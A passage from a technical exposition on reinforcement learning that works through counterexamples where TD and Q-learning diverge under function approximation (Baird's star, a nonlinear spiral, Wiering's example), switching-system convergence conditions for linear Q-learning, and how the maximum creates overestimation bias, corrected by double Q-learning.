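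A general guarantee of convergence therefore has to use some information about the chain, the features or γ. A given problem need not diverge under the wrong sampling, because the proof uses a chain and features chosen to suit q.

### Baird's star

The two-state example has only one parameter, so it might seem that a richer approximator would cure the problem. Leemon Baird's star example, published in 1995, shows otherwise. In the seven-state version in *Off-policy methods with approximation*, six outer states surround a centre. One action leads to the centre, and the other leads to a randomly chosen outer state. The policy under evaluation always goes to the centre, and all rewards are zero. There are eight parameters:

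value of outer state i: 2θᵢ + θ₈ (for i = 1 to 6)

value of the centre: θ₇ + 2θ₈

Under the behaviour policy, the agent moves to the centre with probability 1/7 and to an outer state otherwise, so it visits all seven states equally often. With γ = 0.99, the parameters diverge. They also diverge when each update covers all seven states at once and uses exact expected targets, which removes all randomness.

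The slides start with α = 0.01 and every parameter at 1 except θ₇ = 10. The outer states then have the value 3 and the centre has the value 12, so every target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each outer state has an error of +8.88 and the centre has an error of −0.12. After one sweep that averages the seven updates, the outer values have risen to 3.127, closer to the old target. But the centre has risen to 12.151, which raises the target, so the outer error has grown to 8.903.

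The shared parameter θ₈ causes the divergence. It counts once in each outer value and twice in the centre's value, and the updates at all six outer states raise it. When these states all have the same error δ, their combined updates raise each outer value by 10αδ/7 and the centre's value by 12αδ/7. The outer targets therefore rise by 12γαδ/7, which exceeds the rise in the outer values if γ is above 5/6. Only the centre's own update lowers θ₈, and at γ = 0.99 the centre's error is just 1% of its value. With equal sampling and small steps, the values diverge for γ above 15/17, or about 0.88. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, they eventually double about every 290 sweeps.

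As in the two-state example, stability returns if enough of the updates are made at the right state, which here is the centre. At γ = 0.99, this takes more than about 86% of the updates. The evaluated policy would spend all its time at the centre after the first step.

Unlike the two-state example, Baird's example has an approximator that can represent any seven state values exactly, because its seven feature vectors are, as the slides note, linearly independent. Projection then changes nothing, and fitting each backup in full would multiply the largest error by 0.99 per sweep. Only the incremental updates diverge, because each correction also changes the values of other states. Updates can therefore diverge even when the approximator can represent every possible answer. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy remark that full fitting and incremental updates have similar convergence properties, and in the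 two-state example both fail at the same γ when the small steps sample the states equally. Baird's example is an exception that arises with off-policy sampling.

### A spiral that diverges on-policy

With a nonlinear approximator, even on-policy sampling may not be enough. TD(0) then uses the derivative of the estimated value with respect to θ in place of the feature. With a single parameter, the update is

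θ ← θ + α [ r + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s) ] · dV_θ(s)/dθ.

The 1997 paper gives an example with three states and zero rewards. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves on around a circle, from state 1 to 3, from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1. It visits all three equally often. One can treat the three values as a point in three-dimensional space, where the true values are the origin. As θ varies, the representable points form a curve in the plane of points whose coordinates sum to zero. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021) uses an explicit formula for it:

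V_θ(s) = e^(εθ) [ a(s) cos(kθ) + b(s) sin(kθ) ], with k ≈ 0.866.

Here ε is a small positive number. In the original example, b is the vector a rotated by 90° within the plane. As θ increases, the point circles the origin and slowly moves outwards. With ε = 0.1, its distance from the origin roughly doubles each full circle.

On this plane, a backup rotates the point by 60° and multiplies its distance from the origin by γ/2. A tabular method would follow these backups and converge to zero. The approximator can move only along its spiral, which runs nearly at right angles to the line towards the origin. The shrinking therefore has almost no effect on θ, but the rotation increases θ, which moves the point outwards along the spiral.

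The following numbers are for γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and θ = 0, with a = (1, −0.5, −0.5):

| State | Value | Expected target | Error | Derivative | Error × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.225 | −0.775 | 0.10 | −0.078 |
| 2 | −0.500 | 0.225 | 0.725 | 0.70 | 0.508 |
| 3 | −0.500 | −0.450 | 0.050 | −0.80 | −0.040 |

The average of the last column is 0.13, so θ rises by 0.13α on average. The same holds everywhere on the spiral, apart from the scale. If ‖V_θ‖² is the mean square of the three values, the average update is

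α ‖V_θ‖² [ 3γ/8 − ε(1 − γ/4) ].

The bracket is positive whenever ε is below 3γ/(8 − 2γ), which is about 0.44 for γ = 0.9. For such ε, θ keeps rising, and it rises faster as the values grow. In the linear examples a small enough γ guarantees stability, but here a divergent spiral exists for every positive γ.

If the spiral wound the other way, the same updates would move the values towards zero. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, point out that the divergence also disappears if the chain is reversible. The backup then has no turning component, and the average TD(0) update is gradient descent on a fixed error, even for a nonlinear approximator. Gradient descent may still stop at a poor local minimum.

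Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analyse only the average update in the limit of small steps, and say a rigorous proof would have to connect this with the noisy algorithm. They call the approximator "somewhat contrived" and present the example as a warning, not as a reason to avoid all nonlinear approximators. They leave open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way.

### A partial answer for neural networks

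Brandfonbrener and Bruna answer part of this question. They consider homogeneous approximators, for which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies every value by c^h for some fixed h. Linear approximators are homogeneous with h = 1. So are networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, with h depending on the depth. (The theorem also assumes that the function is smooth, which such a unit is not at zero.)

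Homogeneity rules out the spiral's geometry. Scaling the parameters up or down moves the values directly away from or towards the origin, so the updates can always respond to the inward pull of the backup. For average on-policy updates in the limit of small steps, the rate of change of ½‖θ‖² is

h E[ V_θ(s) ( r + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s) ) ] ≤ h ‖V_θ‖ [ ‖R‖ − (1 − γ)‖V_θ‖ ],

where R(s) is the expected reward in state s and the norms weight each state by how often the agent visits it. The inequality is the on-policy argument for linear TD(0) again. It implies that the parameters shrink whenever ‖V_θ‖ is above ‖R‖/(1 − γ). The values must therefore keep returning to that level or below, or at least come arbitrarily close to it.

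This is much weaker than convergence, because the estimates may make large excursions in between and may oscillate forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, the level can be as high as the largest value any policy could achieve. The theorem also does not cover sampling noise, finite step sizes or off-policy data, all of which occur in practice.

Their second result does give convergence to the true values, but under stronger conditions. The chain must be close enough to reversible, relative to how unevenly the approximator responds to corrections in different directions. The approximator also needs at least as many parameters as there are states, so the result does not apply to the large problems where function approximation is most useful. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) shows that even the spiral example converges if the approximator is rescaled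 so that it behaves almost linearly during training.

### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". The slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* state that any two of these are safe together, but that all three may lead to instability. They add that divergence can occur even with exact expected updates instead of random sampling, when evaluating a fixed policy without exploration or greedy action selection, and with a linear approximator.

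The rule about pairs holds for linear approximators and a fixed policy. Using a table, learning from whole returns, or sampling on-policy is enough on its own to prevent divergence, provided the step sizes are suitable.

"Off-policy" here means that the relative frequency of updates to each state differs from how often the policy would visit it. This mismatch makes the two-state example diverge, even though it has only one possible policy. Dynamic programming is also off-policy in this sense, because it backs up all states equally.

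TD learning can converge even when all three ingredients are present. In the two-state example with γ = 0.8 and equal sampling, all three are present and θ converges to zero. Whether TD diverges depends on the size of γ, the features and how far the sampling distribution is from the on-policy one.

Removing one ingredient of the triad does not guarantee convergence either. The spiral example uses a nonlinear approximator and bootstrapping, and it diverges even though its data are on-policy. The claim that any two ingredients are safe together is therefore false in general, but it is true for a fixed policy with linear function approximation. Accounts of the triad sometimes blur this point. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with showing that off-policy learning can diverge with nonlinear approximators. Their 1997 paper contains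 two separate examples, one off-policy with a linear approximator and one on-policy with a nonlinear approximator. The book adds in a footnote that on-policy learning can also diverge.

*Learning to Play* concludes from the triad that on-policy methods are preferable. With linear features and a fixed policy, on-policy learning has been proved to converge. With a neural network, learning on-policy removes one known cause of divergence, but no theorem guarantees convergence. The counterexamples were designed to diverge, so they cannot show how often networks diverge in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* studies that question by experiment.

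## What the maximum adds: Q-learning with linear approximators

The counterexamples so far evaluate a fixed policy. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimated value at the next state, so the policy it learns about changes whenever a different action has the highest estimate. The maximum makes the update nonlinear in θ even when the approximator is linear. Wiering's example has only one parameter, so we can compute the maximum's effect exactly.

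### The same data with and without the maximum

The two states, A and B, have estimated values 0.5θ and θ, and the correct θ is zero. Nine of the ten actions in A leave the agent there, and the tenth takes it to B for one last update. Wiering uses an algorithm with a model of where each action leads, so its target in A is based on the higher of the two estimated values, whichever action the agent takes.

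For positive θ and γ = 0.9, each update in A adds 0.2αθ and the single update in B subtracts αθ. With h updates in A per episode, θ grows when h > 1/(0.5γ − 0.25), which equals 5 for this γ. Random actions give h = 10 on average, so θ grows by about αθ per episode. A greedy agent goes straight to B, so h = 1 and θ shrinks by 0.8αθ per episode.

This example diverges only with a lot of exploration. If the agent acts at random with probability ε and greedily otherwise, it leaves A with probability 1 − 0.9ε at each step, so h = 1/(1 − 0.9ε). With γ = 0.9, θ grows only if ε is above 0.89, and the threshold falls only to 0.83 as γ approaches 1. With fully random actions, θ grows for any γ above 0.7.

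Wiering does not write out the arithmetic for SARSA, which does not diverge here. Keep the random actions, and replace the higher value in the target by the value of the state the agent really enters. With γ = 0.9, a transition from A back to A has the target 0.45θ and changes θ by −0.025αθ. The transition from A to B still adds 0.2αθ. An average episode has nine transitions of the first kind, one of the second and the final update in B, so the total change is

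(−9 × 0.025 + 0.2 − 1)αθ = −1.025αθ.

On exactly the same data, θ therefore shrinks without the maximum and grows with it.

The same thing happens in ordinary Q-learning, which has no model of where the actions lead. Take a single state with ten actions. Nine stay in the state and have the estimated value 0.5θ, and the tenth ends the episode and has the estimated value θ. Q-learning then makes the same two updates as above. Each episode has nine updates that increase θ instead of ten, so θ grows by 0.8αθ.

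The instability here has the same cause as in the examples without a maximum. For positive θ, evaluating the fixed policy "always move to B" would produce the same targets and would also diverge on random data. With the maximum, nobody has to choose this badly matched policy in advance, because Q-learning selects it from the current estimates.

### Errors on the high side

Wiering considers only positive starting values. Suppose instead that θ = −1. The values of A and B are now −0.5 and −1, so the higher one belongs to A. The target in A is 0.5γθ, and each update there changes θ by

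0.5α(0.5γθ − 0.5θ) = −0.25α(1 − γ)θ.

This moves θ towards zero for every γ below 1, as does the update in B, so the estimates converge however long the agent stays in A.

The table shows all four cases for γ = 0.9. The last column assumes α = 0.1 and the average number of updates in A.

| State value used in the target | Actions | θ at the start | Change per episode (small α) | θ after 50 episodes |
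|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two | Random | 1 | +αθ | 103 |
| State actually reached | Random | 1 | −1.025αθ | 0.0045 |
| Higher of the two | Greedy | 1 | −0.8αθ | 0.014 |
| Higher of the two | Random | −1 | −1.25αθ | −0.0015 |

The first and last rows differ only in the sign of the initial error. With a fixed policy, one parameter and zero rewards, the sign could not affect how the size of the error changes on average, because the average update would multiply positive and negative errors by the same factor.

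The asymmetry holds more generally, for a simple reason. Each action's value is a linear function of θ, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex: its slope never decreases as θ rises. Suppose that there is one parameter and no feature is negative. The average Q-learning update is then αg(θ), where

g(θ) = E[ φ(s, a) ( r + γ max_b φ(s′, b)θ − φ(s, a)θ ) ]

is also convex, since it adds convex functions with weights that are not negative. If learning can settle at θ∗, then g(θ∗) = 0, and convexity gives

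g(θ∗ + x) + g(θ∗ − x) ≥ 0 for every x > 0.

The update that pulls θ back from a point above θ∗ is therefore never stronger than the one that pulls it back from the same distance below, and it may even push θ further away. In this setting a larger θ means that no estimate is lower and some are higher. Overestimates are thus less stable than underestimates, and anything that raises the estimates, such as an exploration bonus, moves them towards the less stable side. (A convex g can also be zero at two values of θ or at none.)

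This effect does not involve noise, so it is separate from overestimation bias. It depends on the assumptions about the features. With several parameters, a change in θ can raise some values and lower others, so there may be no "high side". With a single parameter but features of both signs, g need not be convex.

### Q-learning as a switching system

For more than one parameter, Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe the maximum as a switch between linear updates. Take two parameter vectors θ and θ̄. The difference between their highest action values at s′ lies between the smallest and the largest of the differences

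φ(s′, b)·(θ − θ̄)

over the actions b. It must therefore equal some weighted average of these differences. The weights are not negative and add up to 1, so they define a random policy μ at s′.

Now let θ̄ be a solution θ∗ of the projected Bellman equation. The average Q-learning update then becomes

θ(t + 1) − θ∗ = (I − αA_μ)(θ(t) − θ∗),

with A_μ = E[ φ(s, a)(φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, μ))ᵀ ],

where I is the identity matrix and φ(s′, μ) is the average feature vector when μ chooses the action. This is the same matrix as in off-policy evaluation of μ by linear TD(0). At each step, Q-learning therefore changes its error exactly as an evaluation of some policy would, but the policy can be a different one at the next step.

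Switching between these evaluations can cause divergence even if each would converge on its own. For example, suppose one matrix sends (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another sends it to (0, 2x). Applying either matrix twice gives zero, but alternating them sends (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and so on.

The joint spectral radius measures the worst growth that any such sequence can produce. For a set of matrices M, it is

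ρ = lim (largest norm of any product of k matrices from the set)^(1/k), as k → ∞.

For the two matrices just described, ρ = 2. For Q-learning, the set contains one matrix I − αA_π for each deterministic policy π. Including stochastic policies does not change ρ, because their matrices are averages of the deterministic ones.

Lee and Lim prove that if ρ < 1, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution and the average updates converge to it exponentially from any starting point. To prove this they construct a special norm. Pick a number β between ρ and 1, and measure an error x by

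‖x‖∗² = Σ β^(−2k) · (largest squared length of x after any k updates), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum is finite because k updates can enlarge x by at most a constant times (ρ + δ)^k, where δ is as small as we like. Each real update uses up one of the k possible updates, so it reduces this norm by a factor of at least β. All the possible updates contract in the same norm, so their order doesn't matter.

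If the condition holds for one step size, it holds for all smaller ones. Lee and Lim also cover samples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. With a small constant step size α, the expected error then falls to a level of order √α. They do not analyse data from a single trajectory, where successive samples depend on each other.

One of their examples has three states, two actions and γ of about 0.80. It has eight deterministic policies, and each of the eight matrices shortens every vector by at least 3%, so ρ < 1. This condition is hard to check in larger problems. Ten states with four actions each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, and John Tsitsiklis and Vincent Blondel showed in the 1990s that the joint spectral radius is hard to compute or even to approximate.

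With one parameter, the matrices are numbers, and ρ is the largest of their absolute values. In Wiering's example with γ = 0.9 and random actions, ten of every eleven updates are in A. The average update multiplies θ by 1 + α/11 under the policy "move to B" and by 1 − 1.25α/11 under "stay in A". Hence ρ > 1, and θ diverges if it starts positive. When the steps are small, θ keeps its sign, so the maximum always selects "move to B".

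A value of ρ above 1 does not always lead to divergence, because the maximum may never produce the sequence of updates that makes the parameters grow without bound. Lee and Lim give an example with one state, zero reward and two actions with features 1 and −2. The first action makes up 90% of the samples, and γ and α are both 0.9. When θ is positive, the first action has the higher value and the update multiplies θ by 0.397. When θ is negative, the second action has the higher value and the factor is −1.304. Repeating the second factor would make the magnitude of θ grow without bound, but it can apply only once, because it makes θ positive and the first factor then keeps it positive. Starting from −1, θ becomes 1.304, then 0.518, then 0.206, and keeps shrinking.

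The large factor in this example comes from the step size. For general α it is 1 − 2.56α, which falls below −1 only when α exceeds 0.78. With smaller steps both factors lie between −1 and 1, so ρ < 1 and the theorem applies. The example shows that ρ < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, though it doesn't establish that the maximum will stabilise Q-learning when an update is unstable even for small steps.

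### Full fits and small steps

Projected value iteration backs up all the values in full and then fits θ to the results by weighted least squares. Q-learning looks like a gradual version of this, and the two methods have the same possible limits, but Lee and Lim give two examples in which only one of them converges. Both examples have a single action, so the maximum does not cause the difference.

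If θ_fit is the parameter that a full fit would produce from the current θ, the average Q-learning update is

θ ← θ + αE[ φφᵀ ] (θ_fit − θ).

With one parameter and zero rewards, θ_fit = mθ for some number m. Repeated fitting converges if m lies between −1 and 1. Small steps towards mθ converge whenever m < 1, even if m is a large negative number, because each step moves θ towards zero and stops well short of mθ.

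The first example has two states with features 1 and −10, and both lead to the second state. The designer samples the first state 99% of the time, and γ = 0.9. Here m = −4.03, so repeated fitting overshoots zero by more each time and diverges. Q-learning with α = 0.1 reaches zero in one step. That step size is a special case, but the average update converges for every α below 0.2.

The second example is a single state that leads back to itself, with the feature 10 and γ = 0.9. Here m = 0.9, so repeated fitting converges. With α = 0.5, however, the factor αφ² is 50, so Q-learning moves 50 times the distance to the fitted value and turns θ into −4θ. Again, any α below 0.2 would converge. This sort of divergence comes from a step size that is too large for the features, which is easy to fix. By contrast, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example has m = 1.08 with equal sampling and γ = 0.9,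 so it diverges under repeated fitting and also under small steps, however small they are.

With several parameters, small steps can diverge even though repeated fitting converges, as in Baird's star. So in general, convergence of one method does not guarantee convergence of the other.

### A convergence condition and its correction

Is there a condition on the data that makes linear Q-learning safe? Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proposed one that resembles the on-policy argument for TD(0). The behaviour policy is fixed and tries every action. For any θ, let a_θ be the greedy action in state s. Their condition was that

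E[ (φ(s, a)·x)² ] > γ² E[ (φ(s, a_θ)·x)² ]

for every θ and every nonzero vector x, where s and a come from the behaviour policy. The left-hand side measures how much the updates know about the direction x from the actions the agent takes. The right-hand side measures how strongly a change in that direction can affect the greedy targets.

Melo and colleagues have since published a corrected version with a stronger condition:

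E[ (φ(s, a)·x)² ] ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² E[ (φ(s, a_θ)·x)² ] for some η > 0.

The factor of 2 comes from a step in the proof that compares two runs of the algorithm with different parameters. Each run has its own greedy policy, and both policies contribute to the bound on the difference between the targets. The corrected bound uses the sum of the two contributions, where the original used only the larger one.

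Under the original condition, γ could be anything below 1 if the greedy actions had the same feature statistics as the agent's own actions. In 2008 Melo and colleagues therefore interpreted the condition as requiring the behaviour policy to be close to the policy the algorithm is meant to find. Under the corrected condition, even identical statistics are enough only if γ < 1/√2, or about 0.71. The same limit applies whenever all actions have feature vectors of equal length. The corrected paper concludes that the condition "will seldom be met in practice".

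The condition is strict in the tabular case, where every state-action pair has its own feature. Any action can be greedy for some θ, so the condition requires the agent to choose each action with a probability above 2γ². This means γ < 0.5 with two equally likely actions and γ < 0.22 with ten, although tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1.

The condition is also too strict for some problems with shared parameters. In Lee and Lim's example with features 1 and −2, the left-hand side is 1.3x² and the greedy average can be as large as 4x², so the condition guarantees convergence only for γ below about 0.40. But with small steps, the average update moves θ towards zero from both sides for every γ < 1. Failing the condition therefore does not mean that Q-learning will diverge. Melo and colleagues stress that their conditions are only sufficient.

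### Greedy policies and on-policy data

In Wiering's example, SARSA converges on data that make Q-learning diverge, which suggests that on-policy learning might be enough to prevent divergence. But an agent can improve only if its policy depends on its estimates, so a maximum over those estimates can still affect which actions it chooses, and therefore the data, even when the target contains no maximum.

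Melo and colleagues prove that linear SARSA converges with probability 1 if there are finitely many states, the agent keeps trying every action with at least some fixed probability, and the policy changes smoothly enough with θ. For each fixed policy, the on-policy matrix pulls θ towards that policy's own limit, but as θ changes, so do the policy and its limit. This disturbance is proportional to C, a bound on how fast the action probabilities change with θ. The pull has a minimum strength that does not depend on C, so it outweighs the disturbance when C is small enough.

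The theorem gives no explicit upper bound on C, and it does not cover a greedy policy, which can switch actions abruptly after a tiny change in θ. Reducing exploration to zero breaks the condition because it brings the policy closer to greedy. Without smoothness the estimates may oscillate, as Geoffrey Gordon showed in a 1996 example. As Wiering notes, Gordon later proved that the parameters of linear SARSA still stay within a bounded region when the policy changes.

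Fairbank and Alonso (2012), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, test greedy policies in a problem with continuous actions. The agent starts at position x = 0 and makes two moves, a₀ and a₁, each of any size. A move of size a gives a reward of −ka², and after the second move the agent receives a final reward of −x². Rewards are not discounted, and the best policy is not to move.

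The approximator gives the position after each move the value

−cx² + wx + a constant,

where c is fixed and the agent learns w and the constant. The greedy first move is then

a₀ = w₁ / (2(c₁ + k)).

With c₁ = k = 0.01, this is 25w₁, so even small errors in w₁ send the agent far from the origin and change the data it learns from. The weights w₁ and w₂ for the two moves also both depend on the same two underlying parameters, with w₁ = 10p₁ + p₂ and w₂ = −p₁ − p₂.

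Fairbank and Alonso first analyse a related method that learns the slope of the value function directly. Near-continuous updates of p₁ and p₂ follow a linear system with eigenvalues 45 ± 45.22i, whose positive real part makes the parameters spiral outwards. If the method learned w₁ and w₂ separately, the eigenvalues, which can be checked from their matrix, would be −1 and −50.25, and learning would converge. The divergence therefore depends on shared parameters, as in the fixed-policy examples.

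The evidence for TD(λ) and SARSA(λ) is experimental. Fairbank and Alonso use the same kind of problem and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the greedy moves. The two algorithms make identical updates here because the action values are computed from the reward and the value of the next position. With λ = 0, the parameters move away from the correct solution and end up circling on a closed loop. This is an oscillation, since the parameters stay bounded, although Fairbank and Alonso call it divergence. With λ = 1 and different constants, the parameters keep growing throughout a run of up to ten billion updates. Without the noise, learning settles on a suboptimal policy.

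The growth with λ = 1 is more surprising, because TD(1) does not bootstrap and, with a fixed policy, is gradient descent on a squared error. Here each update also changes the greedy moves, which changes the positions the agent visits and the returns it tries to fit, so the squared error itself keeps changing. Neither on-policy data nor the absence of bootstrapping is therefore a general safeguard against divergence once the policy depends on the estimates.

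The result does not contradict Gordon's, which concerns finite problems. In Fairbank and Alonso's problem the moves have no upper limit, and both the moves and the positions used as features grow in proportion to the parameters. An agent with a short list of actions cannot diverge this way, although its estimates may still oscillate.

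## How the maximum turns errors into overestimates

The divergence in Wiering's example needs no noise. Overestimation bias, by contrast, comes from errors in the estimates and affects even a table. To prove that the highest estimate tends to be too high, let X₁, …, Xₙ be the estimated values of the n actions in a state. The largest of them is never below any particular Xⱼ, so E[ max Xᵢ ] ≥ E[ Xⱼ ] for every j. This includes the j with the highest mean, and therefore

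E[ maxᵢ Xᵢ ] ≥ maxᵢ E[ Xᵢ ].

The two sides are equal only if some action with the highest mean always has the highest estimate. In auctions, the same effect is called the winner's curse, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the prize.

### The size of the bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for a simple case. Suppose all n actions in the next state have the same true value, and the approximator adds to each an independent error, uniform between −ε and ε. If we rescale the errors to lie between 0 and 1, the largest of them has the mean n/(n + 1). On the original scale this is

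2ε · n/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The backup multiplies this overestimate by γ, so each target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bias is 0.9 × 9/11, or about 0.74, for ten actions and 0.30 for two.

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. If the best action leads the others by more than 2ε, errors cannot change which action ranks first, and there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect a large bias in navigation, where many small movements lead to almost equally good positions, and a small bias in games with few good moves.

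The errors need not be independent, or even random. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a lower bound for any set of errors that average zero over the n actions. If all actions have the true value V and the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is at least

V + √( C/(n − 1) ).

To prove the bound, suppose no error exceeds M. Since the errors add up to zero, their squares have the largest possible sum when n − 1 of them equal M and the last equals −(n − 1)M. That sum is n(n − 1)M², and it must be at least nC, so M is at least √(C/(n − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, the highest estimate is too high by at least 1/3. The bound falls as n grows only because it describes the pattern of errors that produces the smallest overestimate. For typical errors, the bias grows with the number of actions.

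Van Hasselt and colleagues also show overestimation without any noise in the data. In each state of their example, all ten actions have the same true value. They fit a polynomial for each action to exact values at a different set of states. The polynomials disagree between those states, and the highest of them is above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial fits the sampled states better but overestimates more between them, so using a more flexible approximator does not necessarily reduce overestimation.

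### When the bias leads to wrong choices

Thrun and Schwartz also derive a condition under which they expect learning to fail. In their setting the agent gets a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and every action has a certain outcome. The correct values then rise towards the goal by a factor of 1/γ per step, and the agent finds its way by moving to higher values. Let c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), and suppose every backup along the path overestimates the next value by c. The last action before the goal has the value 1, and the one before it has γ(1 + c) instead of γ. If this exceeds 1, the values no longer rise towards the goal. They therefore expect failure when

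γ > 1/(1 + c).

With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the limit on γ is about 0.92.

A low γ also causes problems on long paths, because it makes the values far from the goal tiny and the differences between neighbouring values even smaller. Suppose the agent has correctly learned all the later values on a path of length L and now makes one biased update at its start. The values keep rising along the path only if γ^(L−1) − γ^L is at least γc. With five actions and L = 60, no γ satisfies this unless ε is below about 0.0094, or roughly 1% of the reward at the goal. These calculations assume the largest possible bias, so they show where failure becomes likely in a hard case but do not prove that learning fails.

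In Thrun and Schwartz's experiments, a simulated robot with five actions had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. Even with the best of six approximators, which fitted local polynomials to stored examples, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, the highest value they tried. With a network with linear outputs, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1. Thrun and Schwartz attribute this to overestimation, but the size of an error at one moment cannot establish the cause, because an unstable update could produce equally large errors.

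### Bias and divergence in one recursion

A simple model separates the two. Let e(k) be the error after k rounds of updates, and suppose

e(k + 1) = ρe(k) + b.

Here ρ is the fraction of the existing error that survives a round, and b is the new bias that the maximum adds. For ρ ≠ 1, the solution is

e(k) = ρᵏe(0) + b(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is between 0 and 1, the error settles at b/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, it grows by b per round, and if ρ > 1, it grows exponentially. Full backups of a table contract in the maximum norm, which keeps ρ at γ or less. In the example with ten actions, the bias of 0.74 per backup therefore accumulates to at most about 0.74/0.1 = 7.4. This is a large error when rewards between 0 and 1 limit the true values to 10. It can cause soft divergence, but it stays bounded.

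Shared parameters can raise ρ above 1. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, each full fit multiplies the error by 1.08 when γ = 0.9. Both cases in the table start with no error and add the same bias of 0.74 each round.

| Rounds | Error with ρ = 0.9 | Error with ρ = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 423 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 20,200 |

The bias remains in the first case even though the updates are stable. Removing it would not make the second case stable, because the two-state example diverges from any nonzero initial error even without the bias.

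The model treats the error as a single number, but Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, show that real tabular Q-learning has both features at once. They study a constant step size α below 1 and independent samples. Whatever the greedy policy is at the moment, the average update multiplies the largest existing error by at most

1 − αd_min(1 − γ),

where d_min is the smallest share of updates that any state-action pair receives. This is always below 1, and with bounded rewards the estimates stay bounded too. Yet if the initial errors average zero, the expected error is never negative afterwards. To prove this, Lee and colleagues compare Q-learning with a process that has the same noise but always uses the truly optimal next action in its target. That process is linear and has no bias. Q-learning's estimates are never below it, because the maximum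 is at least as large as the value of any particular action.

With shrinking step sizes, the bias in a table of values eventually disappears, but this can take a very long time. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives roulette as an example. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of zero. Since walking away is best, the correct value of almost every bet is about −$0.05. After 100,000 updates of every action with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22 when the step size at the k-th update was 1/k. With larger steps of 1/k^0.8, it still valued them at about $9.60.

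Function approximation may also make b depend on the error. Suppose ρ = 0.9, but the random errors grow with the estimates, so ε is always a fifth of e. With ten actions and γ = 0.9, the bias is then 0.9 × 0.2e × 9/11, or about 0.15e. This raises the total factor to about 1.05, so the error diverges, although it would have faded without the bias. Reducing overestimation can therefore restore stability, but only if the factor would be below 1 without the bias.

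### Policies that climb towards errors

When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an agent cannot compare them all. Actor-critic methods therefore train one network, the actor, to output an action and another, the critic, to estimate its value. They adjust the actor's parameters in the direction that most increases the critic's estimate. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) argue that this update turns the critic's errors into overestimates, just as an explicit maximum would.

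They compare two small steps of equal length from the same policy. One follows the gradient of the critic and leads to policy A. The other follows the gradient of the true value function, which the agent does not know, and leads to policy B. Each step is the better one by its own standard, so the critic rates A at least as highly as B, while the true value function rates B at least as highly as A. Now assume that the critic does not underestimate B on average. Then

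critic's value of A ≥ critic's value of B ≥ true value of B ≥ true value of A,

and the critic overestimates the policy the agent actually adopts. The conclusion depends on the assumption about B, so it does not apply to a critic that is already too low.

In two simulated walking tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, overestimated values. They also varied how quickly the target network, a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the targets, followed the critic. The estimates converged at every speed when the policy was fixed, but diverged when the policy kept learning from the critic and the target network followed quickly. This second experiment shows values for only one state in one task, but it supports the idea that a policy that shifts toward actions the critic overestimates can make stable learning unstable.

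### Choosing with one estimate, valuing with another

Q-learning uses the same numbers to choose the next action and to value it, so an action chosen for its lucky error also passes that error on. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning separates the two jobs. It keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and for each transition it does the following:

1. It picks one of the tables at random to update, say Q₁.
2. It finds the action b∗ with the highest value in Q₁(s′, ·).
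3. It moves Q₁(s, a) towards r + γQ₂(s′, b∗).

When it picks Q₂, the roles are reversed. The agent can use both tables to decide how to act, for example by averaging them.

If the errors in Q₂ are independent of those in Q₁ and average zero, the expected value of Q₂(s′, b∗) is the average true value of the actions that Q₁ selects. This is at most the value of the best action, and it is lower if Q₁ sometimes selects a worse one. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0.5, and Q₁ picks the worse one 30% of the time, the expected estimate is 0.85 instead of 1. The bias is zero when all actions are equally good, which is the case where Q-learning's bias is largest.

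Van Hasselt proves that tabular double Q-learning converges to Q∗ under much the same conditions as Q-learning. In roulette, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, it collected far more reward, although its value estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate after 10,000 steps. Choosing better actions requires ranking them correctly, which is possible even when the value estimates are poor.

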